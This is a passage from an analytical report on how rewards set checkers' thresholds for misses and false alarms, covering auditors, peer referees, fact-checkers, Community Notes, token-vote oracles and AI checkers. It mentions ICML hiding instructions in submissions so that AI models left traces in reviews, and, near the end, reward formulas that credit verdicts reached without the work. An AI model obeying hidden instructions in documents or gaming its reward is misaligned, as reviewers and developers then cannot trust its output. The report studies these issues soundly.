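Liability works in the opposite direction. If a company goes bankrupt without a warning from its auditor, investors may sue the auditor and a regulator may punish it. A lawsuit is less likely when the auditor gave a warning and the company survived, so liability mainly increases M. By the formula, auditors facing more liability should warn more of the companies that later fail and more of those that survive, which means fewer misses and more false alarms.

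The increase may have to be large to offset the fear of losing clients. In the example, the expected penalty for a miss would have to rise from 9 to 45 to bring the threshold back to 10%. If only one miss in five led to a successful claim, each claim would have to cost the auditor 225. A small audit firm might go bankrupt before paying that much, so the threat should have more effect on large firms, which have more to lose. Assigning auditors independently, as in Gujarat, would restore the 10% threshold without raising liability, because auditors would no longer lose clients by flagging them.

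The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which placed the auditors of US listed companies under the PCAOB, a board that can investigate and fine them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but the proposal failed. Auditors therefore faced more scrutiny but still depended on their clients for future fees.

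Myers, Schmidt and Wilkins (2013), in *An Investigation of Recent Changes in Going Concern Reporting Decisions*, compared auditors' warnings before and after these events.

| Change after 2001 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Largest audit firms | Fewer | No corresponding increase |
| Smaller audit firms | More | Fewer |

The smaller firms behaved as the liability argument predicts. They issued warnings about more companies that later failed and more that survived, as a checker does when it lowers its threshold for warning without getting better at telling the two groups apart.

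The largest firms' results look more like an improvement in skill. If the checker in the running example raised its d′ from 2.12 to 3 and still caught 86 faults, its false alarms would fall from 130 to about 24. Greater liability could contribute to this kind of improvement, since an auditor with more to lose has more reason to investigate carefully. Large firms may also find it easier to pay for the extra work.

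Other changes around 2001 could have produced some of the same results. When more companies are in danger of failing, an auditor should warn on weaker evidence even if the penalties it faces haven't changed, which might explain some of the smaller firms' extra warnings. If the largest firms dropped their most doubtful clients, their false alarms could also have fallen without any gain in skill.

### Large firms and the fear of lawsuits

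*Auditor size and going concern reporting* (Berglund, Eshleman and Guo, 2018) found that the Big Four, the largest international accounting firms, were less likely than other auditors to give a warning to a company that survived. It found no difference in misses. If fear of lawsuits were the main difference between large and small audit firms, large firms should raise more false alarms, not fewer. Fewer false alarms with about the same rate of misses again suggests better evidence. The results held under several ways of matching the firms' clients, which makes it less likely that the Big Four had easier cases.

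Large firms can still respond to sanctions by lowering their threshold for warnings. In 2009, Sweden's audit regulator began disciplining significantly more auditors over going-concern reporting. Auditors of private companies then gave more warnings to companies that went bankrupt and to those that didn't, and the Big Four changed more than small firms. This fits the prediction for liability better than the US results after 2001 do.

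Auditors may also care about their reputations, which both kinds of error can damage. After a US rule required audit firms to name the partner in charge of each audit, only the Big Four began issuing fewer going-concern warnings. Their partners may have wanted to be known for accuracy rather than caution. If so, naming partners increased the penalty for false alarms as well as for misses, whereas lawsuits mostly penalise misses.

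### Audits of AI developers in Illinois

A new Illinois law, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, will require large AI developers to hire their own auditors. From 2028, companies that train the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million must have an independent third party audit their compliance with the Act's safety rules every year. California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

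The Act lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but it bars either from having a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the audit's results. So the developer can't offer a bonus for a favourable report. But it can hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor that reports a violation may still lose future fees.

The Act doesn't limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same auditor. Gujarat's old system had such a limit, and its auditors still missed most violations. The Act also doesn't provide for repeat checks of the auditor's work. Its civil penalties fall on developers, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and it gives private parties no new right to sue. Any liability for an auditor's misses would have to come from other laws. The auditor's reputation is at some risk, because the lead auditor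 must sign the report and the developer must publish a redacted copy.

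## Peer review: referees who bear little of the cost of mistakes

An auditor can lose a client or face a lawsuit. A referee for a journal or conference normally risks neither. Editors ask other researchers to read a manuscript and recommend that they accept it (a pass) or reject it (a flag), usually for no pay. More than 8,000 people reviewed for the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and all of them were volunteers, according to Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*

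If a referee wrongly recommends rejection, the authors usually send the paper elsewhere, and the referee hears no more about it. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues. If a referee wrongly recommends acceptance, the error may not be found for years, and readers rarely know who the referees were. The editor sees the report but can't see how much time the referee spent on it. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Reimagining Peer Review Process Through Multi-Agent Mechanism Design*, describe how publishing leads to tenure and promotion, while reviewing earns almost nothing.

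Suppose a referee loses 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss. With the yes/no signal of the running example, reading a manuscript lowers the referee's expected loss by 0.63 compared with flagging everything or passing everything. If the referee bears the loss for only one error in 50, the reduction falls to about 0.013, which gives the referee little incentive to spend a day reading.

Weak penalties also let other motives set the threshold. Referees often work on the same problems as the authors, so they may gain something, g, from a rival's rejection. A referee then flags when

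p > (F − g) / (F + M).

If the penalty is 1 for rejecting a sound paper and 9 for accepting a flawed one, a gain of 0.1 from rejecting lowers the referee's threshold for rejection only from a 10% chance of a flaw to 9%. If the penalties are a fiftieth as large, the same gain makes it worthwhile to reject a paper that the referee knows is sound. A wish to please an influential author would raise the threshold.

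A referee who wants to save effort can decline the invitation, praise the paper and correct a few typos, or reject it with complaints that fit almost any manuscript. At a conference that accepts a quarter of submissions, a referee who rejected every paper unread would agree with the final decision about three-quarters of the time. An editor who judged referees by this rate of agreement might not notice that this one hadn't read the papers.

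### How many faults referees find

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, tested 607 of the peer reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. They took three published clinical trials, added nine major errors to each, and gave some reviewers short training courses. Before training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors, so they missed about 71%. They found 2.71 in the next paper and 3.0 in the last. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection.

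A referee can miss most of the errors in a paper and still reject it. If reviewers had an independent 29% chance of finding each error, 95% of them would find at least one of the nine. If the paper had only one error, 71% would miss it. Reviewers most often found the biased randomisation, meaning that the trial described in the paper had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with under 40% of the rest. Because every paper contained planted errors, the trial of reviewers could not show how often they reject sound papers.

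Researchers now test AI reviewers the same way. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. The best system made 512 comments and the worst made 125. Litvak did not check which comments were correct, so the best system may have caught more errors partly because it had a lower threshold for flagging problems.

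In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured both misses and false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and had AI systems review the altered and unaltered copies. Their own system, which looks up cited papers and runs code to check numbers, caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions caught 61% and 81%. False-alarm rates were below 10% for most systems, but the researchers judged each criticism separately, so these rates are not the share of sound papers that a system would reject.

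Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 caught about 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught about 12%. These rates can't be fairly compared with those of the human referees in the BMJ trial, because the planted errors were too different.

### Why disagreement is not an error rate

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, for which the organisers chose 170 of 1,678 submissions. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021.

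| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 2021 figures count 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on about 27% of the remaining papers.

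These percentages do not measure how often a committee was wrong. In the running example, two checkers with independent errors disagree on 19.4% of items, although each is wrong on only 11%. Two checkers with identical errors never disagree, so a flaw that both NeurIPS committees overlooked counts as agreement.

Committees can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. NeurIPS committees judge how interesting a paper is as well as whether it is correct, and there has to be a cutoff for acceptance. The organisers asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, and 48% of the responses described a borderline paper with no real disagreement. The 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16% if decisions that the committees had marked as close count as agreements.

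In several disagreements, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed. NeurIPS eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, about 2% of the 203 disputed papers, because of what it considered fatal flaws.

Even a direct comparison may not persuade referees that they made a mistake. After seeing the other committee's reviews, only 7% of respondents said the other committee had made the right decision, while 45% stood by their own committee's decision.

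### When a referee can hand the work to AI

Language models have made it easier to submit a plausible report without reading the paper. *Buying the Right to Monitor* (Hakobyan, 2026) models people who can decline to review, read carefully or submit an AI-written report. In the main numerical example, taking on a review lowers a person's payoff by 0.08, and looking like a good reviewer raises it by 0.25. Careful reading lowers the payoff further, by an amount that varies from person to person. An AI report earns a fraction γ of the 0.25, depending on how convincing it looks.

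Submitting an AI report is therefore worth 0.25γ − 0.08, which is positive when γ is above 0.32. Below that point, only people whose effort of careful reading is below 0.17 accept, and they all read the paper carefully. Above it, everyone accepts, and the newcomers all submit AI reports, so the share of careful reviewers drops suddenly from 100% to 12.5%. As AI reports become more convincing, careful reviewers begin to switch too. At a γ of 0.6, only those whose effort is below 0.10 still read the paper, and the editor, who has more willing referees than before, learns less from them.

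Hakobyan advises editors to look for AI reports and, at the same time, accept more papers. Authors spend effort polishing their manuscripts, which impresses only referees who read them and doesn't increase the total number of papers accepted. Authors therefore waste less effort when referees stop reading. Discarding AI reports makes polish worthwhile again, and Hakobyan requires the editor to leave authors no worse off, so the editor compensates them with a higher acceptance rate. In the same model, editors should usually accept fewer papers before AI reports become common.

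The NeurIPS results give a separate reason not to become more selective. If the conference had accepted only the papers that one committee chose for a talk or a "spotlight", about 3% of submissions, the other committee would have rejected 89% of them.

Hakobyan's advice depends on referees ignoring the risk of being caught. In the example, a referee who is caught loses the reward for appearances and another 0.05. If referees took this into account at a γ of 0.6, AI reports would stop being worthwhile once the editor caught more than 35% of them. A larger penalty would lower this threshold. Suppose that, instead of imposing the 0.05 penalty, the editor rejected the referee's own submission, which had a 30% chance of acceptance and would have been worth 1. The expected loss of 0.3 would lower the threshold to about 16%.

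### Sanctions at conferences

Large conferences can impose this kind of penalty because many of their referees are also authors. In 2025 CVPR, a computer-vision conference, rejected 19 papers because their authors had been negligent reviewers. ICML, a machine-learning conference, watermarked its 2026 submissions with hidden instructions that led AI models to leave traces in the reports they helped write. It then rejected about 500 papers linked to referees who had broken its rules on AI use. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rejoinder*, present these watermarks as an example of mechanism design in peer review.

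Penalties like these deter failures that organisers can see, such as a missing report or one written by an AI model. A referee who skims the paper and writes two plausible paragraphs still goes unpunished. The penalties also fall on co-authors who may have had nothing to do with the review. No one yet knows whether the penalties have made referees more accurate.

### Paying for careful reviews

A flat fee gives people a reason to accept invitations but not to read more carefully. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) proposes a system in which researchers earn credits for the quality of their reviews. When they submit their own papers, they bid these credits for a limited number of review slots, and every winner pays the highest losing bid.

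An author who values acceptance at 100 credits and has a 30% chance of it should bid 30, so weak papers should drop out before they take up a referee's time. But authors may misjudge their chances. When NeurIPS surveyed its authors in 2021, the median author predicted about a 70% chance of acceptance, while the true rate was about 26%. If all authors were equally overconfident, prices would rise and the same papers would win, but authors who were more overconfident than others could outbid those with better papers.

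The reviews themselves earn credits through a form of peer prediction:

1. Three referees score the paper on several criteria, starting with those that take least effort to judge, such as clarity, and ending with overall quality.
2. For each criterion, referee A predicts referee B's score, sees referee C's score and then makes a new prediction.
3. A earns more for accurate predictions. B earns more if seeing C's score improved A's prediction of B's.

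The referees take turns in these roles. Srinivasan and Morgenstern prove that careful, honest reviewing is an equilibrium if the rewards for the harder criteria are large enough to outweigh the extra work. Referees are also better off in this equilibrium than in the one where nobody reads anything. The proof assumes that the referees share an accurate understanding of how scores vary together. Even then, honest reviewing is the better strategy only on average. A referee who alone notices a broken proof would probably lose credits on that paper, because the other referees' scores would make the low score harder to predict.

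Farooq and Iqbal propose credits that researchers can save, so that someone could review this year and submit next year. They would judge reviews partly by blinded ratings from authors. If authors rated favourable reviews higher, the ratings would reward referees for misses.

In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider how large a reward would have to be. In their model, authors choose between exploratory research and research designed to get accepted, while referees choose between careful assessment and quick judgements based on surface signs of quality. Superficial reviewing makes writing for acceptance more rewarding, and the resulting flood of papers makes superficial reviewing more tempting.

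In their numerical example, an acceptance is worth 1 to an author. If all authors write for acceptance, a referee gains 0.2 more from a superficial review than from a careful one. An extra reward of more than 0.2 per careful review would therefore restore careful reviewing whatever the authors do. If referees and authors measured value on the same scale, and an acceptance were worth $5,000, that threshold would be $1,000 per review. The alternative is for the institution itself to pay for careful assessments of more than 75% of submissions.

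The reward could be temporary. When 80% of authors initially wrote for acceptance and 80% of reviews were superficial, a reward of 0.3 eventually made careful reviewing common enough to continue without the reward. Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, not as estimates for any real conference.

The reward must also go only to careful reviews. A journal could identify careful referees by planting errors in papers, as in the BMJ trial, but each test would take hours of an expert's time.

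### Faster reviews and the fear of losing goodwill

Journals that have tried paying referees have mostly rewarded participation or speed, which are much easier to observe than accuracy. In a 2014 experiment by Chetty and colleagues, summarised by Srinivasan and Morgenstern, cash, shorter deadlines and social incentives all led referees to finish sooner, but the quality of their reports did not change. In a later trial at *Critical Care Medicine*, an offer of $250 made people slightly more likely to accept an invitation to review and brought their reports in about a day earlier, with no detectable difference in quality.

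A common objection to paying referees is that they review out of a sense of duty, and money could turn a favour into a badly paid job. They might then do less, or refuse to review for journals that don't pay. Chetty and colleagues found no sign that cash undermined referees' own motivation or slowed their reviews for other journals.

The two trials are good evidence that modest payments for speed do not reduce referees' goodwill. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of paying for accuracy, because neither trial tied the money to the faults a referee found. A referee could meet a deadline by starting earlier, without reading more carefully. Unpaid rewards can have a similar weakness. Su and colleagues warn that public recognition may encourage referees to pursue speed or reputation instead of quality.

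### When later review hides the first referee's work

An editor could also reward a referee when the final decision turns out to be right. However, other referees, the editor and the authors' revisions may all correct a careless first report. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) shows how the chance of later correction weakens the first checker's incentive to be careful.

Let Δ be the increase in the first report's accuracy from careful work. Let S be the probability that later review preserves a correct report, and R the probability that it repairs a wrong one. Careful work then raises the chance of a correct final decision by

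Δ × (S − R).

If later review is equally likely to reach the right decision from either starting point, careful work makes no difference to the outcome, and rewarding the outcome achieves nothing. Ye's alternative is to reward the first checker when the final decision agrees with the first report. Careful work raises the chance of agreement by

Δ × (S + R − 1).

Suppose that careful work costs $7 and raises the first report's accuracy from 60% to 80%, and that later review preserves 95% of correct reports. The table shows the smallest bonus that makes careful work worthwhile.

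| Bonus paid when | Later review repairs 20% of wrong reports | Later review repairs 75% |
|---|---|---|
| The final decision is correct | $47 | $175 |
| The final decision agrees with the first report | $233 | $50 |

When both kinds of bonus reward careful work, the bonus for agreement can be smaller than the other if later review corrects at least half of wrong reports. If editors just follow the first referee, agreement is guaranteed however little effort the referee makes. A journal that could check the first report against the truth would need a bonus of only $35.

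At a journal that rejects most submissions, a referee who always recommended rejection would usually earn the bonus for agreement. Ye's general model doesn't address this problem, because it assumes that the first checker reports whatever the investigation finds, and its main version makes both states of the world equally likely.

### Finding mistakes after the decision

Authors have good reason to expose wrong rejections if the journal lets them. *Hidden Actions and Hidden Information in Peer Review* (Mu, 2024) models authors who know whether their paper is good and a journal that sees only a noisy signal of its quality. An author can challenge a rejection at a cost, and the journal then evaluates the paper from scratch.

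Suppose each evaluation accepts 60% of good papers and 20% of weak ones, and challenging a rejection costs 0.3 of the value of publication. Authors will then challenge only when their paper is good, which raises a good paper's chance of acceptance to 84% and leaves a weak paper's at 20%. This gives authors more reason to produce good work. Mu finds that a journal with limited space can then set a higher standard and still publish more good papers, which brings it closer to the best possible outcome. If a challenge cost less than 0.2, authors would challenge rejections of weak papers too, and a very low cost could lead authors to work less than they would if challenges weren't allowed.

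The benefit depends on the new evaluation being independent, since a second referee with the same prejudice would reject the paper again. Mu also treats the journal as a single decision-maker, so referees have no incentives of their own in the model. A journal could record how often challenges overturn each referee's rejections. But the NeurIPS experiments suggest that many reversals would involve borderline papers, and punishing referees for those would teach them not to reject doubtful papers.

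Some researchers have turned to bounties to address wrong acceptances. The ERROR programme at the University of Bern pays reviewers to examine published papers and adds a larger bonus for more serious errors. Unlike an ordinary bounty, it pays reviewers even if they find nothing. However, the programme needs the authors' cooperation, and authors who doubt their own results may refuse.

Liu and colleagues propose paying for successful reproductions of results as well as for counterexamples and corrections, with the same standard of evidence for each. That would give investigators less reason to look only for faults. With or without this change, the referees who approved a faulty paper would lose nothing unless the journal kept their reports and held the missed error against them.

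## Fact-checking: rewards for agreed verdicts and the cost of silence

Fact-checkers usually choose which claims to examine, whereas a referee is sent a particular manuscript. Most of a fact-checker's misses are therefore false claims it never examined. Suppose the 1,000 items of the running example are claims circulating online, and a fact-checker has time to examine 50. It picks suspicious ones, half of which are false. At the usual error rates (80% hits, 10% false alarms), it labels 20 of these 25 false claims and two or three of the true ones. That leaves 80 false claims unlabeled, of which the fact-checker examined only five.

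Hardly anyone will blame it for the other 75, but a wrong "false" label harms someone who can see who published it. The commentator Candace Owens, for example, sued Lead Stories and USA Today in 2020 over fact-checks of her posts. A Delaware court dismissed the case, but even a failed lawsuit costs the defendant money.

Let F be the fact-checker's cost for a wrong label and M the harm that a miss does to the public. If the fact-checker bears only a share s of that harm, it publishes a "false" verdict when

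p > F / (F + sM).

With an F of 1 and an M of 9, the threshold is 10% for a fact-checker that bears all the harm from a miss, 50% for one that bears a ninth of it and 80% for one that bears a thirty-sixth. At 80%, the formula predicts that the checker with graded evidence would label only 26 of the 100 false claims, along with 3 true ones, even if it examined all 1,000 claims.

A fact-checker that wants to publish "false" verdicts also has a reason to choose claims that already look false. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) compares several correction systems. Among 39 professional organisations, 8% of verdicts were "true", though Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from its readers, was an exception at 74%. When users of the social network X asked its AI assistant, Grok, whether a post was true, 51% of Grok's true-or-false verdicts were "true". The low figure for professional organisations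 probably reflects their choice of claims more than harsh judgement.

### What readers infer from a missing label

Silence can mislead readers if they take it for approval. In the example, an unlabelled claim has about an 8% chance of being false, down from 10% before the fact-checker started. A reader who assumed the fact-checker had examined every claim would put the chance at 2.4%.

Experiments suggest that some readers do make this kind of inference. Wack and Warren cite a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, in which labelling some false headlines made people rate the unlabelled ones as more accurate. They also cite a 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, in which fact-checks and other measures against misinformation reduced belief in false claims but also in true ones. Publishing more "true" verdicts might reduce both misplaced trust and undue suspicion, since readers could then distinguish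 a claim that passed a check from one that nobody had examined.

### How Community Notes rewards volunteers

Volunteers do much of X's fact-checking through Community Notes, a programme that began in 2021 as Birdwatch. They write short notes on posts they consider misleading and rate one another's notes as helpful or not. X displays a note under the post only if the note reaches "Helpful" status. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar system, which the company uses instead of outside fact-checking organisations.

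According to X's guide, which Social Media Today quotes, volunteers gain "rating impact" when they rate a note before it has a status and their rating matches the status it later reaches. They lose impact if they rate it the opposite way. Twitter, as X was then called, announced in 2022 that newcomers would start at zero and could write notes once they reached five. Writers who repeatedly produce "Not Helpful" notes can temporarily lose the ability to write them.

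Other scores determine whose ratings count in the final round of scoring. Under the rules in Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, as they stood in about 2024, roughly two-thirds of a rater's early ratings had to match the eventual status. Anyone who also wrote notes had to satisfy

share rated Helpful − 5 × share rated Not Helpful ≥ 0.

A new note therefore improves the writer's score, on average, only if it is more than five times as likely to end up Helpful as Not Helpful. This means that if raters reach a verdict, the chance that it is favourable must exceed 83%. A volunteer who writes nothing loses no points, however many false posts they have seen.

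Many notes fall short of that standard. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, found that among notes with a verdict, 68.5% of those written by humans and 88.8% of those written by AI were Helpful.

Volunteers also choose which posts to work on, and some mainly want to correct their political opponents. *Private Blotto* (2023) presents one of the few game-theoretic models that deal with this, in which labellers are biased and have some say over which items they label. The paper describes the model as especially relevant to fact-checking on social media.

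### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Raters who are rewarded for matching the final status may predict one another's opinions instead of checking the claim, a weakness of any scheme that rewards agreement. X reduces one form of this problem by not counting a simple majority as agreement.

Its algorithm, as Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, describe it, predicts each rating as

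μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The constant μ reflects how favourably people rate notes in general. The algorithm estimates the other terms from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. The basic rule is to display a note if its helpfulness exceeds 0.4 and its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose 80% of a note's raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20% have a viewpoint of −1, all are equally lenient, and μ is 0.17. Note A appeals to 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, while note B appeals to 70% of each. A would win a simple vote, with 74% support against B's 70%. But the model attributes A's lead to its viewpoint and estimates its helpfulness at 0.33 (the midpoint of 90% and 10%, minus μ). B scores 0.53, so X would display only B.

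The real rule is stricter than this simplified calculation. When fitting the model, the algorithm penalises large helpfulness scores five times as heavily as large viewpoint scores. It therefore tends to attribute support to shared viewpoint where it can, and a note needs more evidence to reach 0.4.

In the early pilot, a note only needed 84% of raters to find it helpful. X introduced the new rule in March 2022 and told raters about it through a banner in the rating interface, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

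The designers accept that the rule will suppress some correct notes. In *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, Keith Coleman argues that displaying a correct note may do harm if readers think it unfair, because they may then trust the whole system less. In the threshold formula, this possible loss of trust counts against displaying even a correct note, much as an auditor may lose a client by reporting a real fault.

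### How X admits AI writers

Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI models that write notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the programme's own team, explains how X admits a model. X examines the model's 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of abuse. A second model, trained on past ratings, then estimates whether people would think the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. None of these tests directly checks whether a note is true.

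After admission, the number of notes an AI writer may submit depends on its hit rate:

(Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes counted.

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Undecided notes lower the rate unless they have fewer than ten ratings, in which case they don't count. To stay at 20%, an AI writer should therefore submit only notes whose chance of becoming Helpful exceeds their chance of becoming Not Helpful by at least 20 percentage points. A note with a 15% chance of Helpful and no chance of Not Helpful would raise a human writer's score but lower the hit rate of an AI writer at 20%.

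X's AI writer, the Community Writer, makes such predictions before drafting notes. In June 2026, its filter discarded 83% of the posts in the largest feed available to it. The discarded posts included about a quarter of those in the feed that had a human-written note reach Helpful status. The filter saves raters' time, and the Community Writer produced 52% of all displayed notes while using 22% of ratings. But the Community Writer is rewarded for finding posts on which people will agree, which are not always the posts that most need correcting.

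### How many misses the display rule costs

Displayed notes seem to be accurate, at least on some subjects. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. However, this figure does not account for false posts without a displayed note. Truong and colleagues cite another study in which 74% of misleading posts that had accurate notes never displayed one.

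Wack and Warren provide the best evidence on the trade-off between misses and false alarms. They collected posts from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok about, and compared Grok's verdicts on 19,042 of them with notes by volunteers and AI writers.

| | Someone wrote a note calling the post misleading | X displayed such a note |
|---|---|---|
| Posts Grok judged false | 25.4% | 7.0% |
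| Posts Grok judged true | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Share of these posts that Grok judged false | 71% | 81% |

Selecting which notes to display raised precision by about ten percentage points. It prevented false alarms on about 830 posts, but it also left about 1,700 false posts without a visible correction, even though somebody had already written one. That is about two extra misses for each false alarm avoided, so selection is better than displaying every note only if a false alarm does more than twice as much harm as a miss.

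Most of this change seems to come from a higher threshold. If we treat each stage as a checker, d′ is about 0.6 for the notes people wrote and 0.7 for the notes X displayed, so the selection did little to improve how well notes separated false posts from true ones. Both values are low partly because many false posts received no note.

These estimates depend on Grok's verdicts. Verdicts from a second AI model, Perplexity's, matched 84% of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Of the displayed notes on posts that Grok rated true, 37% addressed framing, context or minor details without disputing the main claim, so some of the apparent false alarms may have been useful notes.

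Many notes go unshown because they get too few ratings, as well as because of the display rule. R Street Institute counted 31,464 notes by AI writers and found that 71.5%, about 22,500, were still waiting for a verdict. It classed 7,040 of these as short of ratings and the rest as blocked by a filter for one-sided support. If raters had judged all 7,040 and approved them at each writer's usual rate, the share of AI notes on display would have risen from 18.0% to 37.7%. More ratings could reduce misses without a looser rule, although notes that attract few raters may be worse than the others.

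Truong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from simulations in which they knew how helpful each note really was. When every rater judged every note, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of helpful notes. With ratings as sparse as on X, it withheld 30% to 40% even without political polarisation, and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. It usually published less than 20% of unhelpful notes. But when notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful, so strictness did not guarantee high precision. ("Unhelpful" in the simulation means below the display standard, which is not the same as false.)

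X never displays a note that calls a post accurate, whatever ratings the note gets. Volunteers still wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and 61% of the ratings on them were "Helpful", compared with 50% for notes calling a post misleading. Readers could have learned from these notes that someone had checked the post and found it accurate.

Withholding notes may also reduce the number of checkers. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, compared new writers whose first notes scored just above the display cut-off with those whose first notes scored just below it. Writers whose notes appeared were 5% more likely to write another.

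### A late verdict is partly a miss

A note can't correct what people read before it appears. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that Helpful notes took a median of 6.2 hours and an average of 21.7 hours to reach that status after being written. For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before the note received a verdict.

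Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. If half of a post's reposts would have happened by then, the note prevents only 23% of the total. By one estimate, a typical post gets half its views within 79 minutes. Baxter and colleagues object that notes usually appear on viral posts, which people keep seeing for up to 24 hours. They add that notes on some claims about the Israel–Hamas war took about five hours, while professional fact-checks came two to four days later.

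Deciding faster would mean relying on fewer ratings. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that, even now, displayed notes can lose their Helpful status as more ratings arrive. Lowering the standard for early display would reduce delay but probably increase false alarms.

### Settling facts by bond and token vote

A betting site has to pay somebody, so it can't leave a question undecided as Community Notes can. Some sites settle factual questions with UMA, a service on the Ethereum blockchain. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands if nobody disputes it in time. A challenger must post an equal bond, and then holders of UMA's digital token vote. The winner typically gets back its own bond plus half of the loser's. By the deposit formula, a challenger then needs more than a two-thirds chance of winning the vote to expect a profit, even if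 the challenge costs nothing else.

Token holders who vote against the majority lose a small part of their staked tokens. Kleros draws a jury at random, with better odds for people who stake more tokens. Its jurors also lose part of their stake if they vote with the minority, and that money goes to jurors in the majority. A dissatisfied party can pay to appeal to a larger jury.

A dispute in March 2025 showed how such a vote can go wrong. The betting site Polymarket had asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. UMA's voters settled the question as "yes", although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. One large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its clarification of the question but refused to refund people who had bet "no".

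Voters who followed the clarification were in the minority, so the payment rule treated them as wrong. A voter may also have bet on the answer. At a penalty of 0.1%, a voter with $1 million staked would lose $1,000 for voting with the minority. A bet worth more than that could outweigh the penalty if the voter had enough tokens to affect the result. Unlike the Community Notes algorithm, a token vote doesn't require support from people who usually disagree, and it gives the most influence to whoever holds the most tokens.

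### Judging fact-checkers by their methods

A principal can instead judge fact-checkers by how they work. The International Fact-Checking Network, for example, requires its members to disclose their sources and methods and correct their mistakes openly, and outside assessors review whether they do. An assessor doesn't need to know how other people would vote on a claim to see whether a fact-checker found the original document, so a fact-checker who alone finds a decisive document has no reason to hide it.

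Agreement is an unreliable standard even among professionals. Wack and Warren cite a study in which three fact-checkers rated 188 posts and agreed with one another only 59% of the time. If they had been paid for agreeing, much of their pay would have depended on which colleague they were compared with.

Crowds also depend on professional work. R Street Institute found that AI writers often cited Reuters, the BBC and fact-checkers such as Snopes and PolitiFact. If every organisation waited for a consensus before investigating, crowds would have less evidence for reaching one.

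A fact-checker can meet every standard of method and still reach the wrong verdict. It can also keep a perfect record by checking only easy claims. A principal could address the second problem by assigning the fact-checker some claims chosen at random from those readers ask about, and paying for any published verdict, whether "true", "false" or "not enough evidence". It would then have to explain any silence on those claims, and a later review of a sample could reveal misses as well as false alarms.

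## AI models trained as checkers

An AI developer can measure how rewards affect a checker's errors by training two copies of a model under different reward rules and testing both on the same items. An audit firm or a journal can rarely change how it rewards its checkers while keeping everything else the same. The model's reward is a score calculated for each verdict by a formula, and training makes high-scoring verdicts more likely. Nobody has to pay the model for its effort, so the limits on payment in earlier sections matter much less. But a badly chosen formula can still set the wrong threshold, or reward a verdict that the checker reached without doing the work.

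### Right verdicts with invented faults

The AI company DeepSeek encountered the second problem when it trained a model to check mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that developers usually reward mathematical models for a correct final answer. But flawed reasoning can produce a correct answer, and many proofs have no final answer to compare. Models trained this way had high "false-positive rates" as judges of proofs, meaning that they often called flawed proofs valid, which this report counts as misses.

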